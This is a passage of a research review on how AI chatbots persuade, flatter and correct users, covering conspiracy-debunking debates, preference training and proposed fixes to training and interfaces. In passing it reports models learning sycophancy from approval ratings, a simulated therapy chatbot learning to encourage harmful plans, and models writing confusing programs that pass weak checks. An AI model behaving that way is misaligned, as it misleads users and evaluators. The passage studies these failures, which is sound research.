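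### Debates with believers

Costello and colleagues ran two main experiments with online participants in the United States. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, summarized the theory in one sentence, and the participant rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded anyone who rated it below 50.

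For the treatment group, the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo the participant's reasons and rating and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" the participant to stop believing the theory. The control group talked to the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs are better. All participants knew they were talking to an AI. The conversations had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average.

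| Change in belief | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After a debate about the theory | −21.4% | −19.4% |
| After an unrelated conversation | −1.0% | −2.9% |
| Difference between the groups, on the 100-point scale | 16.8 points | 12.3 points |

The average participant's belief began just above 80 and fell to about 65 by the end of the debate, between "uncertain" and "probably true". In the first experiment, 27% of the treatment group ended below 50, compared with 2% of the control group. Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* notes that most people still leaned towards their theory. In it, the psychologist Robbie Sutton argues that the needs behind such beliefs remain.

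Disagreement alone doesn't explain the change. In the conversation about pets, the chatbot also argued against the participant's preference, and this control group did not differ significantly from the other two.

The researchers questioned the first experiment's participants again after 10 days and after two months, and found no significant change in belief since the conversation ended. About a third had dropped out by two months, but even if all of them had returned to their original beliefs, the average effect would still be about 11 points. Belief in conspiracy theories that the chatbot had not discussed fell by 3 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. The debates had the least effect on people who called their theory extremely important to their worldview, but their belief still fell by about 6 points more than the control group's.

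These figures all come from the original article, whose data contained errors. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. Their main analyses now cover 2,044 people, down from the 2,190 in the original summary, and the estimated fall in belief is still about 20%. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two experiments. The numbers above may need small revisions, but the main finding looks secure.

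The model could have persuaded participants with false claims, so Costello and colleagues hired a professional fact-checker to check all 128 claims in a sample of conversations about 11 types of conspiracy theory. The fact-checker rated 127 true and one misleading. About 1% of participants in the second experiment had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control experiments. Their belief in it did not fall significantly, although the group was too small for a precise estimate.

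### Facts, tone and the AI label

The conversations might have changed people's minds through evidence, politeness or personal attention, or because some people may have considered the machine impartial. Costello and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo classify the methods it had used. It labeled 83% of conversations as making extensive use of evidence-based alternative explanations, and most as making only moderate use of rapport-building. Nobody systematically checked these labels, and they describe what the model wrote, which may not be what persuaded people.

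In *Just the facts*, a 2025 preprint, the same team assigned 1,297 people to eight versions of the debate, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues wrote *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* for the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. The report attributes the original effect mainly to the facts in the model's replies, and extends the finding to theories that may rest on prejudice as well as on mistaken evidence.

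Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether a model's label and tone affect how much it changes people's beliefs. They told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. For half of each group, they also told the model, GPT-4o, to sound more like a person. Neither change made a significant difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points, and belief in other claims that most experts reject, such as pseudoscience, fell by 5. In the expert group, 45% of people wrote comments showing that they thought they had talked to a human, while 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

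No group discussed a different topic, so part of the fall might have happened anyway, though the small changes in the original control groups suggest that this part was minor. The comparison between labels is less affected, because everyone had a debate.

Other researchers disagree about the effect of the AI label. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots succeed even though people know they are AI. Boissin and colleagues also mention a working paper in which AI-written corrections were more persuasive when attributed to a human expert. The AI label may therefore make corrections less persuasive or make no difference, but none of these results suggests that the debates worked because people trusted a machine more than a person.

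Facts also seem to work better when a model can answer a person's own reasons for a belief. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. The 789 participants included Democrats who thought the attempt was fake and Republicans who thought it was an inside job. After five exchanges with a model instructed to reduce their belief, people believed their theory 0.38 standard deviations less than a comparison group who had either read a fact sheet or talked to a model about something else.

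New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* adds that the fact sheet contained 15 pieces of information with citations, and that the researchers ran a second experiment after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Because little was known about either event, they told the chatbot to say when it had too little information to draw a conclusion. A chatbot can evidently persuade people without the confident tone that raters and reward models tend to rate higher.

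### How people learn from biased and accurate systems

A system can also change people's judgment without giving any reasons. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In one, 50 participants saw 12 faces for half a second and decided whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. The correct answer was "more sad" exactly half the time, but participants chose it slightly more often than that.

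The researchers trained a common type of image-classification neural network on these answers. They then asked new participants to judge more sets of faces. Each participant gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own.

| Who judged the faces | Share judged "more sad" |
| --- | --- |
| First group of people | 53.1% |
| Network trained on the first group's answers | 65.3% |
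| People who studied the first group's answers | 54.8% |
| New people, before working with the network | 49.9% |
| The same new people, in their last round with the network | 61.4% |

The last figure counts people's own first answers, given before they saw the network's answers for the same faces, so they had picked up its bias and were applying it themselves. They had also leaned slightly towards "more sad" at the start, but practice alone had removed that tendency before they began interacting with the network.

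Glickman and Sharot traced the network's exaggeration to noise in its training data. When they trained it on correct answers but switched 3% of them towards "more sad", its bias stayed at 3%. When the answers were random apart from a 3% tilt towards "more sad", it labelled every set of faces "more sad". If the faces don't help predict the label, always giving the slightly more common answer matches the most labels. For much the same reason, strong optimisation can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a large one in the model.

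A network trained on correct answers was 96% accurate and almost unbiased, and Glickman and Sharot report that people made better judgments when they worked with an accurate system. People's readiness to learn from a machine can therefore improve or worsen their judgment, depending on what the machine has learned.

In this task, people who thought the network's answers came from another person still became more biased, but less than people who knew they came from an AI. This effect of the label need not contradict Boissin and colleagues. Participants who saw only "more sad" could judge the answer only by the source's reputation and past answers, whereas people debating a conspiracy theory could weigh the evidence. An assistant that gives verdicts without explanations may therefore pass on its biases more easily than one that explains its answers, although the experiments on hurried evaluators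 showed that persuasive explanations carry their own risks.

The network, which was not a chatbot, learned from people's answers to the task rather than from their opinion of its answers. The experiment is good evidence that people pick up a system's errors and improve when they use an accurate one, but it doesn't show whether training for satisfaction makes a system more or less accurate.

### Truthfulness after preference-based training

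The early evidence on that point was encouraging. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3. They also tested both models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with a common misconception, and InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often. The preference step doesn't account for all of either improvement, but the model trained to please raters did repeat fewer popular falsehoods.

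More recent results are mixed but include clear improvements. In Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's rerun, training on a reward derived from users' votes made the model more accurate when it could see the full text. Preference training made Tülu 3 models, but not OLMo 2, less likely to abandon correct answers under pressure. Optimisation also reduced sycophancy on the prompts where Shapira and colleagues' reward models favoured correction.

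These cases weaken the claim that approval and truth conflict. A reward based on raters' choices can favour correct answers when the raters or the reward model can distinguish them from incorrect ones.

### Whether an assistant would do this unprompted

The models in the conspiracy experiments had gone through preference-based training, like other commercial assistants of the time. They could still firmly contradict users with accurate evidence and change many users' beliefs. Such training evidently doesn't remove a model's ability to correct people.

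It is much less clear how often assistants use that ability. Costello and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to argue against the theory, and their control groups discussed something else. No group discussed the theory with an assistant that lacked this instruction, such as the ordinary chatbot a believer might ask about the moon landings. That chatbot might correct the error, politely list reasons on both sides, or help the user find more support for the theory.

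A failed part of the study suggests that the instruction mattered. GPT-4 Turbo could argue effectively against participants' theories in conversation, so Costello and colleagues also asked it to write petitions against those theories, intending to see who would sign. For someone who thought the government was hiding aliens, it proposed a petition for more government transparency about aliens, which a believer could support. Crowdworkers later judged 404 of the petitions, and a majority of them considered only 49% to be against the theory. The model may have misinterpreted the task or tailored the petitions to what participants would accept.

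Evidence from ordinary assistants is mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together without being told to, whereas the assistants in the *AI Pandering* audit usually moved towards the simulated user's view. Naveed and Fain's objective chatbot changed few opinions, so a milder instruction may also be too weak. However, it discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, where there may be no false claim to refute.

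To settle this, researchers could randomly assign believers to discuss their theory with a model instructed to persuade them, the same model without that instruction, or a version from before preference training, also without the instruction. Comparing the first two groups would show how much correction depends on the instruction. Comparing the last two would show whether training for approval had made spontaneous correction more or less common.

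Costello and colleagues warn that a model without safeguards could also talk people into false beliefs, and they leave open whether accurate arguments are more persuasive than inaccurate ones. Their participants had also agreed to take part in a paid study. Outside a study, people can end the conversation, and the researchers doubt that many committed believers would seek out such a debate.

### How people rated being corrected

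If people dislike being corrected, training a model on their ratings will discourage it from correcting them, even when correction benefits them. But some participants in the conspiracy experiments were grateful. One, who had believed in the Illuminati, wrote that this was the first response that had "made real, logical, sense". More systematic evidence comes from 101 additional people whom Costello and colleagues recruited through another survey company. After the debate, they trusted AI more than before, by about 0.45 standard deviations. They had no control group, so the increase might have come from any smooth conversation with a capable chatbot, but being contradicted didn't destroy their trust.

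That differs from the experiments on personal conflicts, in which people trusted the approving chatbots more. The difference may be due to the subject, since most people have little at stake in learning that Oswald probably acted alone, while learning that they treated a sister badly reflects on their character. The studies also measured different things. Costello and colleagues compared people's trust before and after a correction, whereas preference-based training depends on which answer people like better. Someone can come to trust a chatbot that corrected him and still prefer one that agrees with him.

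People's reactions also depend on why they think a chatbot is disagreeing with them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes conversations about misconceptions in which the researchers led some participants to see the model as politically biased. Those who received the stronger version of this treatment found the model 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive and trusted chatbots slightly less. They were also 0.20 standard deviations less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. If such users rated the answers, they might give an accurate correction a thumbs-down because of the motive they saw behind it, and a reward model trained on those ratings could not distinguish this from a complaint about the facts.

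## Proposals to change what training rewards

The agreement penalty and the corrections for length and hedging adjust the scores computed from biased ratings without changing the ratings. Other proposals change the ratings, collect them later, or replace them. Each is based on a different view of how human judgment goes wrong.

### Giving doubtful ratings less weight

If someone else can recognise a biased choice, training can count it for less. Horter and colleagues do this by giving every comparison its own reliability weight, ρ, inside the Bradley-Terry formula:

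P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ρ × (r(A) − r(B))))

At ρ = 1 this is the usual formula. At ρ = 0 it predicts an even split whatever the scores are, so the reward model learns nothing from the comparison. To set the weight, a second language model, the judge, estimates the probability D that the rater's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. Then

ρ = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (θ − D)))

where θ is the value of D at which a choice gets half weight, and k sets how abruptly the weight falls around that point. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice that the judge thinks 90% likely to reflect a bias gets a weight of about 0.02, and one it thinks 10% likely gets about 0.98. Horter and colleagues' main experiment used a much sharper cut-off, k = 30 and θ = 0.4. There a D of 0.3 gives a weight of 0.95 and a D of 0.5 gives 0.05, so the method comes close to keeping some ratings and throwing the rest away.

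Whether this changes the outcome depends partly on how sure the judge is. Suppose three raters pick the biased answer to a question and one picks the sound answer. When the two answers have equal scores, each rating raises its chosen answer's score in proportion to ρ, so the sound answer wins only if its total weight is larger. With equal weights it loses by 3 to 1. With weights of 0.02 for each biased choice and 0.98 for the sound one, it wins by 0.98 to 0.06. If the judge is less sure, and gives the biased choice a D of 0.6 and the sound one 0.4, the weights at k = 10 are 0.27 and 0.73, and the biased answer wins by 0.81 to 0.73.

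Lowering ρ for everyone achieves nothing, because the reward model learns larger score differences to express the same choices. A weight that depends only on the question doesn't help either. If the judge gives less weight to every answer to the Linda puzzle because the puzzle tends to mislead people, the one rater who got it right loses as much weight as the three who didn't. Horter and colleagues tested a version of this on a small set of questions and got 9.4% correct answers, no better than the 9.9% they got with no adjustment. A judge that looked at the chosen answer raised the figure to 54.6%.

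### What the reweighting achieved

The larger experiment used the cognitive bias tests that Malberg and colleagues had assembled, except those on stereotyping. Horter and colleagues turned each test into a choice between a sound answer and a biased one. They simulated human raters by labelling the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used its scores to train Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023.

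The model trained with variable weights chose the sound answer 67.6% of the time on new questions, compared with 42.4% for the untuned model and about 2% for a model trained with fixed weights. Guessing would give about 50%. The fixed-weight model amplified the bias of the simulated raters, who had favoured the sound answer in 25% of comparisons.

| Biased labels for each sound one | Sound answers, fixed weights | Sound answers, variable weights |
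| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When the labels were evenly split, fixed weights produced results close to chance, as the formula predicts. The variable weights helped at every ratio, and most at three to one, where they raised the share of sound answers by 66 percentage points. That share still fell as biased labels became more common, probably because the judge then had to separate the answers more sharply to overcome the majority. The model's score on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, barely changed after training, so the method does not seem to have damaged its general truthfulness. Qwen3-8B, another open model, improved from 45.8% to 60.0% with the three-to-one labels.

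The gain varied sharply with how well the judge detected each kind of bias. For the 21 kinds that it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of sound answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with fixed weights. For the four on which the judge was close to guessing, the share was at most one point higher. Horter and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that a useless judge did no further damage, but the share with fixed weights was already near 2%, so it could hardly have fallen.

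The judge also relied on labelled data that might not be available in practice. On some biases it tended to misidentify which answer was biased, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples per bias to find these cases and reverse its scores. They also chose k and θ by trying different values on questions with known answers. A company could do the same for probability puzzles, but for advice about a marriage it would first have to decide which preferences were mistaken, which is what the judge is supposed to estimate.

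Real ratings would also be harder to judge because two real answers may differ in accuracy, length, warmth and many other respects, while every pair in the experiment contained one textbook error and one answer without it. Horter and colleagues tested whether what a model learned would carry over to different questions. Training on a small set of 205 questions raised the share of sound answers to the larger set's anchoring questions from 37.7% to 44.3%, which is still worse than guessing. They did not test sycophancy in conversation, where a judge would have to recognise that a rater had liked an answer because it agreed with the user.

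### Asking after the consequences

A rater may be able to judge advice but lack the relevant facts at the time. A shopper who is told that a printer does everything she needs has good reason to be pleased, but a week later she finds out that it doesn't scan both sides of a page.

Liang and colleagues build on this in *RLHS* (2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Waiting for real consequences would take too long, and most users never report them, so the method simulates them. The assistant gives advice, a language model generates what plausibly happens next, and the evaluator rates the advice only after seeing the result. Training then proceeds as usual on these ratings.

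A hypothetical example shows how delaying ratings can change which chatbot gets the higher score. Suppose 100 people ask a shop's chatbot for a printer, 40 of them need two-sided scanning, and the shop has no printer with that feature. An honest chatbot tells those 40 people that, and they rate it 2 out of 5. The other 60 rate it 5, so its average is 3.8. A chatbot that falsely claims the printer has the feature gets 5 from everyone. If the 40 rate the dishonest chatbot only after a simulated week with the printer, and then give it 1, its average drops to 3.4, below the honest chatbot's.

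Liang and colleagues measured satisfaction and benefit separately in three simulated advice settings and in experiments with people. Hindsight training significantly increased the benefit to users compared with training on immediate ratings, and satisfaction stayed high. This is some evidence against the idea that a developer must lose users' approval by making its model frank. In these settings, satisfaction with advice that served users could replace some of the approval that came from misleading advice.

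The advantage depends on the simulation getting the consequences right. A product listing can show whether a printer scans both sides. But to simulate how a user's sister would react to an apology, the model has only the user's account of the quarrel. If that account made her seem unreasonable, the simulation may show her rejecting the apology, and the rater would conclude that apologising was bad advice. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect will need simulations that adapt to the situation and to what users do.

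Many false beliefs have no consequences that hindsight feedback could show a rater. Someone who leaves a conversation still believing that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon will probably never be harmed by it, and a rater could still be happy with the answer however much later they judged it. Hindsight feedback therefore works better for correcting bad decisions than false beliefs, unless the simulated future includes someone showing the user the evidence.

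People are also biased when they judge outcomes. They tend to blame a good decision for a bad result, even when the result was bad luck. Showing evaluators several possible outcomes of the same advice would help with that, but not with *loss aversion*, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Suppose some advice is equally likely to lead to a gain of £150 or a loss of £100, an average gain of £25. Someone who feels losses twice as strongly as gains would experience it as worse than doing nothing (75 − 100 = −25), and her ratings would teach the assistant to advise against it.

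### Building loss aversion into the training objective

Loss aversion need not be an error. If losing £100 makes a person more miserable than winning £150 makes her happy, an adviser might reasonably respect that. KTO, a 2024 training method, applies this idea more fully than most. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues named it after Kahneman and Tversky and based its objective on the two psychologists' prospect theory, which describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point.

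KTO doesn't need comparisons. It takes single answers labelled good or bad, which makes it a natural fit for thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. For each answer, let s be the logarithm of its probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the base policy. The reference point, z, is roughly the average of s over the model's own answers. Leaving out a constant that sets the scale, the objective assigns

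value of a good answer = w₊ / (1 + e^(−(s − z)))

value of a bad answer = w₋ / (1 + e^(−(z − s)))

and training raises the average value. A good answer gains value as the model becomes more likely to give it, and a bad one gains value as the model becomes less likely to. If w₋ is larger than w₊, avoiding bad answers matters more than producing good ones, which is the formula's version of loss aversion. Developers can also set the two weights equal, or use them to compensate for having many more labels of one kind.

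The curve flattens at both ends, so an answer at the reference point has about 14 times as much influence on training as one where s is 4 below it. As a side effect, if one careless user gives a thumbs-up to an answer that everything else in the data pushes against, that rating will have little effect on training, even without a judge model to identify the mistake.

This helps with isolated errors but does little about errors that many users share. If most users give a thumbs-up to agreement, agreement is not an outlier, and training reinforces it like any other approved behaviour. Williams and colleagues used KTO in the simulation where a therapy chatbot learned to encourage harmful plans. KTO's realistic model of how people value things evidently did not prevent the chatbot from learning to exploit the users whose feedback trained it.

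KTO and Horter and colleagues' method thus start from the same psychology but apply it in opposite ways. The reweighting experiment treats a systematic departure from rational choice as a reason to trust a rating less, whereas KTO treats it as a description of what people want, which the training objective should reflect. Which approach is better depends on the bias. People don't want to commit the conjunction fallacy, but many would defend their dislike of losses even after hearing the argument against it.

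### Written principles and rubrics

Developers can also take human raters out of part of the process. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares answers using a list of written principles, and the reward model learns from those comparisons. The original version used these comparisons for harmlessness and kept human ratings for helpfulness. Rubrics are similar but more detailed. A rubric lists what an answer should contain or avoid, and a grader, usually another language model, awards points for each item.

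A rubric can reward things that people undervalue in the moment. It might add points for stating the strongest evidence against the user's view, or deduct them for undeserved praise of the user's essay. This assumes that the people who write the rubric know which features matter and that the grader can recognise them, and either assumption can be wrong.

Sycophancy is hard to write a rule against. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that the term has no consistent definition. Researchers have used it for agreeing with a false claim, for excessive praise and for withholding criticism. If a rubric penalised only the first, an assistant would get full marks for calling a weak business plan brilliant, as long as it got the market facts right. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so the other forms of sycophancy could become more common as agreement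 with false claims disappears.

Well-meant rules can also introduce bias. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a model on written criteria for values such as supportiveness, inappropriate agreement grew with the number of training steps, even though no person had rated the answers. The bias came from the choice of values. A team that writes a rubric may also share an outlook that a large, varied group of raters would not, and the rubric then applies that outlook to every answer.

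The grader adds errors of its own. Horter and colleagues had their judge compare each pair of answers in both orders because language models tend to favour an option based on its position. A grader that scores a confident tone as knowledge when applying a rubric would bring back the preference for assertiveness that the rubric was meant to remove. The grader's errors are also more uniform than a crowd's, because it has the same biases in every comparison, whereas some of the biases of forty contractors cancel out.

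### The risk of stubbornness

A rule against giving in to users can make a model ignore them when they are right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that measures against sycophancy should preserve a model's ability to revise its answers. A patient who says "I don't think that dose is right" has given the assistant only weak evidence, but if she adds that she weighs 45 kilograms, it should reconsider. A rubric that counts every changed answer as a failure would train the assistant to keep its original answer even then.

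To distinguish sycophantic shifts in belief from rational responses to new information, a grader needs to know how much the answer should have changed. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2026) try to make this distinction using Bayesian reasoning. They note that tests relying on a known right answer are of limited use for subjective or uncertain questions.

Suppose a model gives its answer a 60% chance of being right, odds of 1.5 to 1, and the user then mentions a fact that is three times as likely if the answer is wrong. The odds should fall to 0.5 to 1, or a 33% chance. A model that stays at 60% has failed to take the fact into account, and one that drops to 5% has responded to something besides the fact. A reward that shrinks with distance from 33% would discourage both errors, whether or not the original answer was right. The difficulty is that someone or something has to estimate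 how much more likely the fact is if the answer is wrong. For a personal dispute, that estimate may be little better than an opinion.

*Self-Augmented Preference Alignment for Sycophancy Reduction in LLMs* (2025) aims to make models treat the answer a user seems to expect as a claim to check, rather than ignore it. It introduces a dataset for assessing the user's expected answer and uses it in preference training. The paper reports a significant reduction in sycophancy across several tasks. Since the method still trains on preferences, this result suggests that the form of the training matters less than what the preferred answers demonstrate.

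Training could target unwarranted agreement alone if models represented it differently from warranted agreement. A study presented in October 2026 at EMNLP, a language technology conference, suggests that they do. According to the French technology site Clubic's article *« Tu as raison »*, four researchers found separate internal representations for flattery, sycophantic agreement and well-founded agreement. By acting on these representations, they could strengthen or weaken each behaviour without much effect on the other two. The description matches *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, by Vennemeyer, Duong, Zhan and Jiang, which first appeared as a preprint in 2025.

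This is more encouraging than Fein and colleagues' attempt on reward models, where removing the preference for wrong suggestions also reduced helpful agreement. The two results concern different networks: a language model about to agree may encode an estimate of whether the claim is true, while a reward model only has to produce one number. If the separation holds up, a developer could measure the signal for unwarranted agreement in the language model and subtract it from the reward, as Papadatos and Freedman did with a cruder signal. Nobody has shown that the separation would survive such training, and the model might learn to agree with false claims without triggering the signal.

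A narrow correction may also work on one measure and not on another. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce sycophancy by changing only a small number of a model's neurons, using very little training data. This reduced deference on two of the measures in Syco-Bench, a set of sycophancy tests. But another version of the correction did better on several tests with the larger of two Gemma-2 models and worse with the smaller one. Because the term sycophancy covers many behaviours, a single improved score is a poor basis for choosing between remedies.

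### Answers that a program can check

For mathematics, programming and many factual questions, training can reward correctness directly, so the rater's fatigue, beliefs and taste for polish don't affect the score. The best evidence for this comes from a comparison by Wen and colleagues, in which models rewarded for actual correctness gave more right answers, and their wrong answers were easier to detect.

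An automatic check has to be thorough. In the same study, the models that learned to write confusing programs were also scored by a program that ran only the two easiest tests. A weak automatic check, like a hurried rater, can accept wrong answers that look right under light inspection.

Checkable rewards can also increase overconfidence. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. If a model has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average, while answering "I don't know" earns nothing. Training will therefore teach the model to guess, and to guess without hedging if hedging gains no points. Raters who prefer a confident tone also encourage this, but the scoring rule can cause it without them.

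Taking points away for wrong answers changes this. If an error costs c points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above c / (1 + c). At c = 1 that is 50%, and at c = 3 it is 75%. A developer can go further and reward honest doubt. Let the model state a probability q along with its answer, and let the reward be

1 − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is right 70% of the time expects 0.79 points if it says 70%, but 0.70 if it claims certainty and 0.75 if it says 50%. Its best policy is to report the true figure. This is a rare case in which a reward would directly correct a bias that approval tends to strengthen, and it needs only a large supply of questions with known answers.

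Personal advice has no comparable supply of checkable answers. A company that rewards correct answers in mathematics and approval in everything else may produce an assistant that is careful with calculations but too quick to take the user's side in a quarrel. Good calibration on exam questions may not carry over to personal advice, and an assistant's obvious skill at technical problems could make its flattery more convincing.

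### Whose preference counts

All these methods except KTO allow something to overrule what a rater said at the time.

| Proposal | What it assumes about ratings | What can overrule them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability weights | Some reflect known biases that a third party can spot | A judge model |
| Hindsight feedback | People judge well once they know the result | The same person's later rating |
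| KTO | Loss aversion is part of what people value | Nothing |
| Principles and rubrics | Rule-writers know better than raters what matters | The rules and their grader |
| Checkable answers | Liking an answer is no test of its truth | A program with an answer key |

An obvious objection to reinterpreting raters' choices is that it is paternalistic, because the developer decides that a rater didn't mean the choice she made. Horter and colleagues raise this objection to their own method, which lets a language model discount what people explicitly said they preferred. They reply that they reinterpret choices only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that mental shortcuts may serve people well but still not be worth passing on to a model, because its users might accept its answers with little questioning.

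Discounting a rater's first choice is defensible in the Linda puzzle, because almost anyone who sees the mistake will accept the correction after a minute's thought. It is harder to defend when people stand by their choices. Someone who refuses to sell a family shop that loses money may be committing the sunk cost fallacy, keeping the shop because of what she has already spent on it. She may also care about the shop. A judge model that sees only her rating of two answers cannot distinguish these reasons.

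The reply also fits the experiment better than it would fit a product, because the researchers knew which bias each question tested. In a real system, the judge would examine millions of ratings on every subject and would itself determine which ones the psychologists' findings applied to. If it classified religious belief or distrust of banks as irrational, it could reduce the weight of ratings from everyone who held those views, even to 0.02, without their knowing.

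One argument for correcting raters' biases is that ratings used in training affect the answers strangers will get, and a person's right to prefer flattery doesn't obviously include a right to have others flattered. Another is that ordinary training isn't neutral either. It lets 70 raters outvote 30, relies on instructions that a company wrote, and favours the views of users who click the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so a developer who refuses to correct for biases has still decided whose preferences will shape the model.

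These points justify some interference with ratings, but not in secret. A developer could limit the discounts to errors where the right answer can be demonstrated, publish the list of those errors, and check whether the discounts affect some groups of raters more than others. In doubtful cases, it could show the rater the judge's objection and ask her to choose again. If she changes her mind, training can use the new choice at full weight. If she says she knows the shop is losing money and wants to keep it anyway, the objection was mistaken and her original rating should count.

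## Proposals to change the interface

Asking a rater to reconsider takes a moment and may change her choice. A developer can do something similar for ordinary users, without retraining the model, by changing what appears on the screen and when. Most such designs target *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and give too little attention to evidence against it. Others target confirmation bias or overconfidence, or rewrite the user's message so that the model has less to agree with.

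### Answering before the AI does

People who see an AI's answer first may start from it and never work out their own. *Cognitive forcing* makes people think about a question before they can accept an answer. It comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to catch hasty conclusions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three forcing designs with two ordinary AI interfaces and with no AI, in an experiment with 199 people.

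Participants looked at a picture of a meal and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. In one forcing design, people made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The ordinary designs showed it immediately.

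The forcing designs significantly reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions, though people still followed some even when they would have chosen better on their own. People who enjoy mental effort benefited most. The result combines the three designs, so it doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tried a related design with a current model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked 398 people to write an essay on the four-day working week, using two summaries of evidence for it and two of evidence against it. One group had no AI, and another had an ordinary chatbot from the start. A third group began with a tutoring version of the chatbot and could switch to the ordinary one only after their draft contained a position and an argument for it. A progress ring showed how close they were. The fourth group also began with the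 tutor, but each person could switch after the same delay as someone in the third group, however little they themselves had written.

On average, text copied from the AI made up 27% of the essays by people who had to take a position, compared with 47% for people with the ordinary chatbot. The average was 25% in the group given the same delay, so the drop was probably due to the tutor or the delay, not the requirement to take a position.

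Everyone then judged eight AI-written passages, half of which contained planted errors, without AI help. Across all groups, people identified 49% of the flawed passages (779 of 1,592). Those who had been required to take a position finished faster than those given the copied delay and were about as good at spotting errors. Two problems weaken this comparison. The researchers recruited the delay group later instead of assigning people at random, and 34 of its 94 members submitted their essays before the ordinary chatbot became available, 14 of them because of a timer fault.

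A forcing design can also ask questions about the AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task before they judged its draft. Some answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some about what would happen if a key step changed, and some answered both kinds. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most and didn't add to mental load. Asking both kinds was no improvement and may have done harm.

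None of these experiments measured confirmation bias, and having users take a position first could make it worse. Someone who has just written that the four-day week is a good idea may read the chatbot's answer as support. If the chatbot is shown the user's position, it could also simply agree with it. A safer version would record the user's answer but withhold it from the chatbot until the chatbot had answered. This would also be in line with Batista and Griffiths's advice to ask for evidence before revealing a guess.

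### Confidence in numbers and words

An assistant that displays its uncertainty could make readers less overconfident. Readers may need this because just having the option to ask an AI seems to discourage people from admitting ignorance. In two experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without AI withheld judgment 36% and 44% of the time. People who could consult an AI almost never withheld judgment, although they were equally free to do so. In a later experiment, AI advice nearly doubled people's confidence.

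The simplest way to display an assistant's confidence is as a number. One of the ordinary designs in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment added the line "The AI is X % confident in its suggestion" whenever the simulated AI was unsure. The forcing designs still did better than the ordinary ones, so showing a percentage may not be enough to make people stop and think. A real assistant's number would also need to be well calibrated, since a high figure beside a wrong answer could make people more likely to accept it.

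Wording can convey a model's confidence, as Steyvers and colleagues showed by matching the wording of explanations to that confidence. But hedged wording can also be a form of politeness. The phrase "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" may reflect uncertainty about a claim, or it may be a polite way to tell the user that the claim is false.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how readers take such phrases. The researchers gave seven models, including GPT-5.5, requests for study help that contained a false statement. They showed some of the replies to 300 English, German and Chinese speakers, who rated the statement's accuracy before and after reading. Some replies said outright that the statement was wrong, some only hinted that it was, some praised or confirmed the statement before hinting, and some simply affirmed it.

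Among English and German speakers, only outright corrections reliably lowered belief in the false statements. After a correction, English speakers rated the statement inaccurate only 46.7% of the time, and German speakers 43.8%. After hints alone, both groups did so about 29% of the time. Among Chinese speakers, only praise or confirmation followed by a hint changed beliefs significantly, and the reason for this difference is unclear from the study.

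The length of the replies probably made the corrections harder to notice. Replies to these requests averaged about 47 lines, of which two or three contained any pushback. An interface could move the correction out of the reply and into a box at the top that marks the statement as wrong. This seems worth testing because it doesn't require changing the model's knowledge, but the experiment compared only wordings.

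### Arguments for both answers

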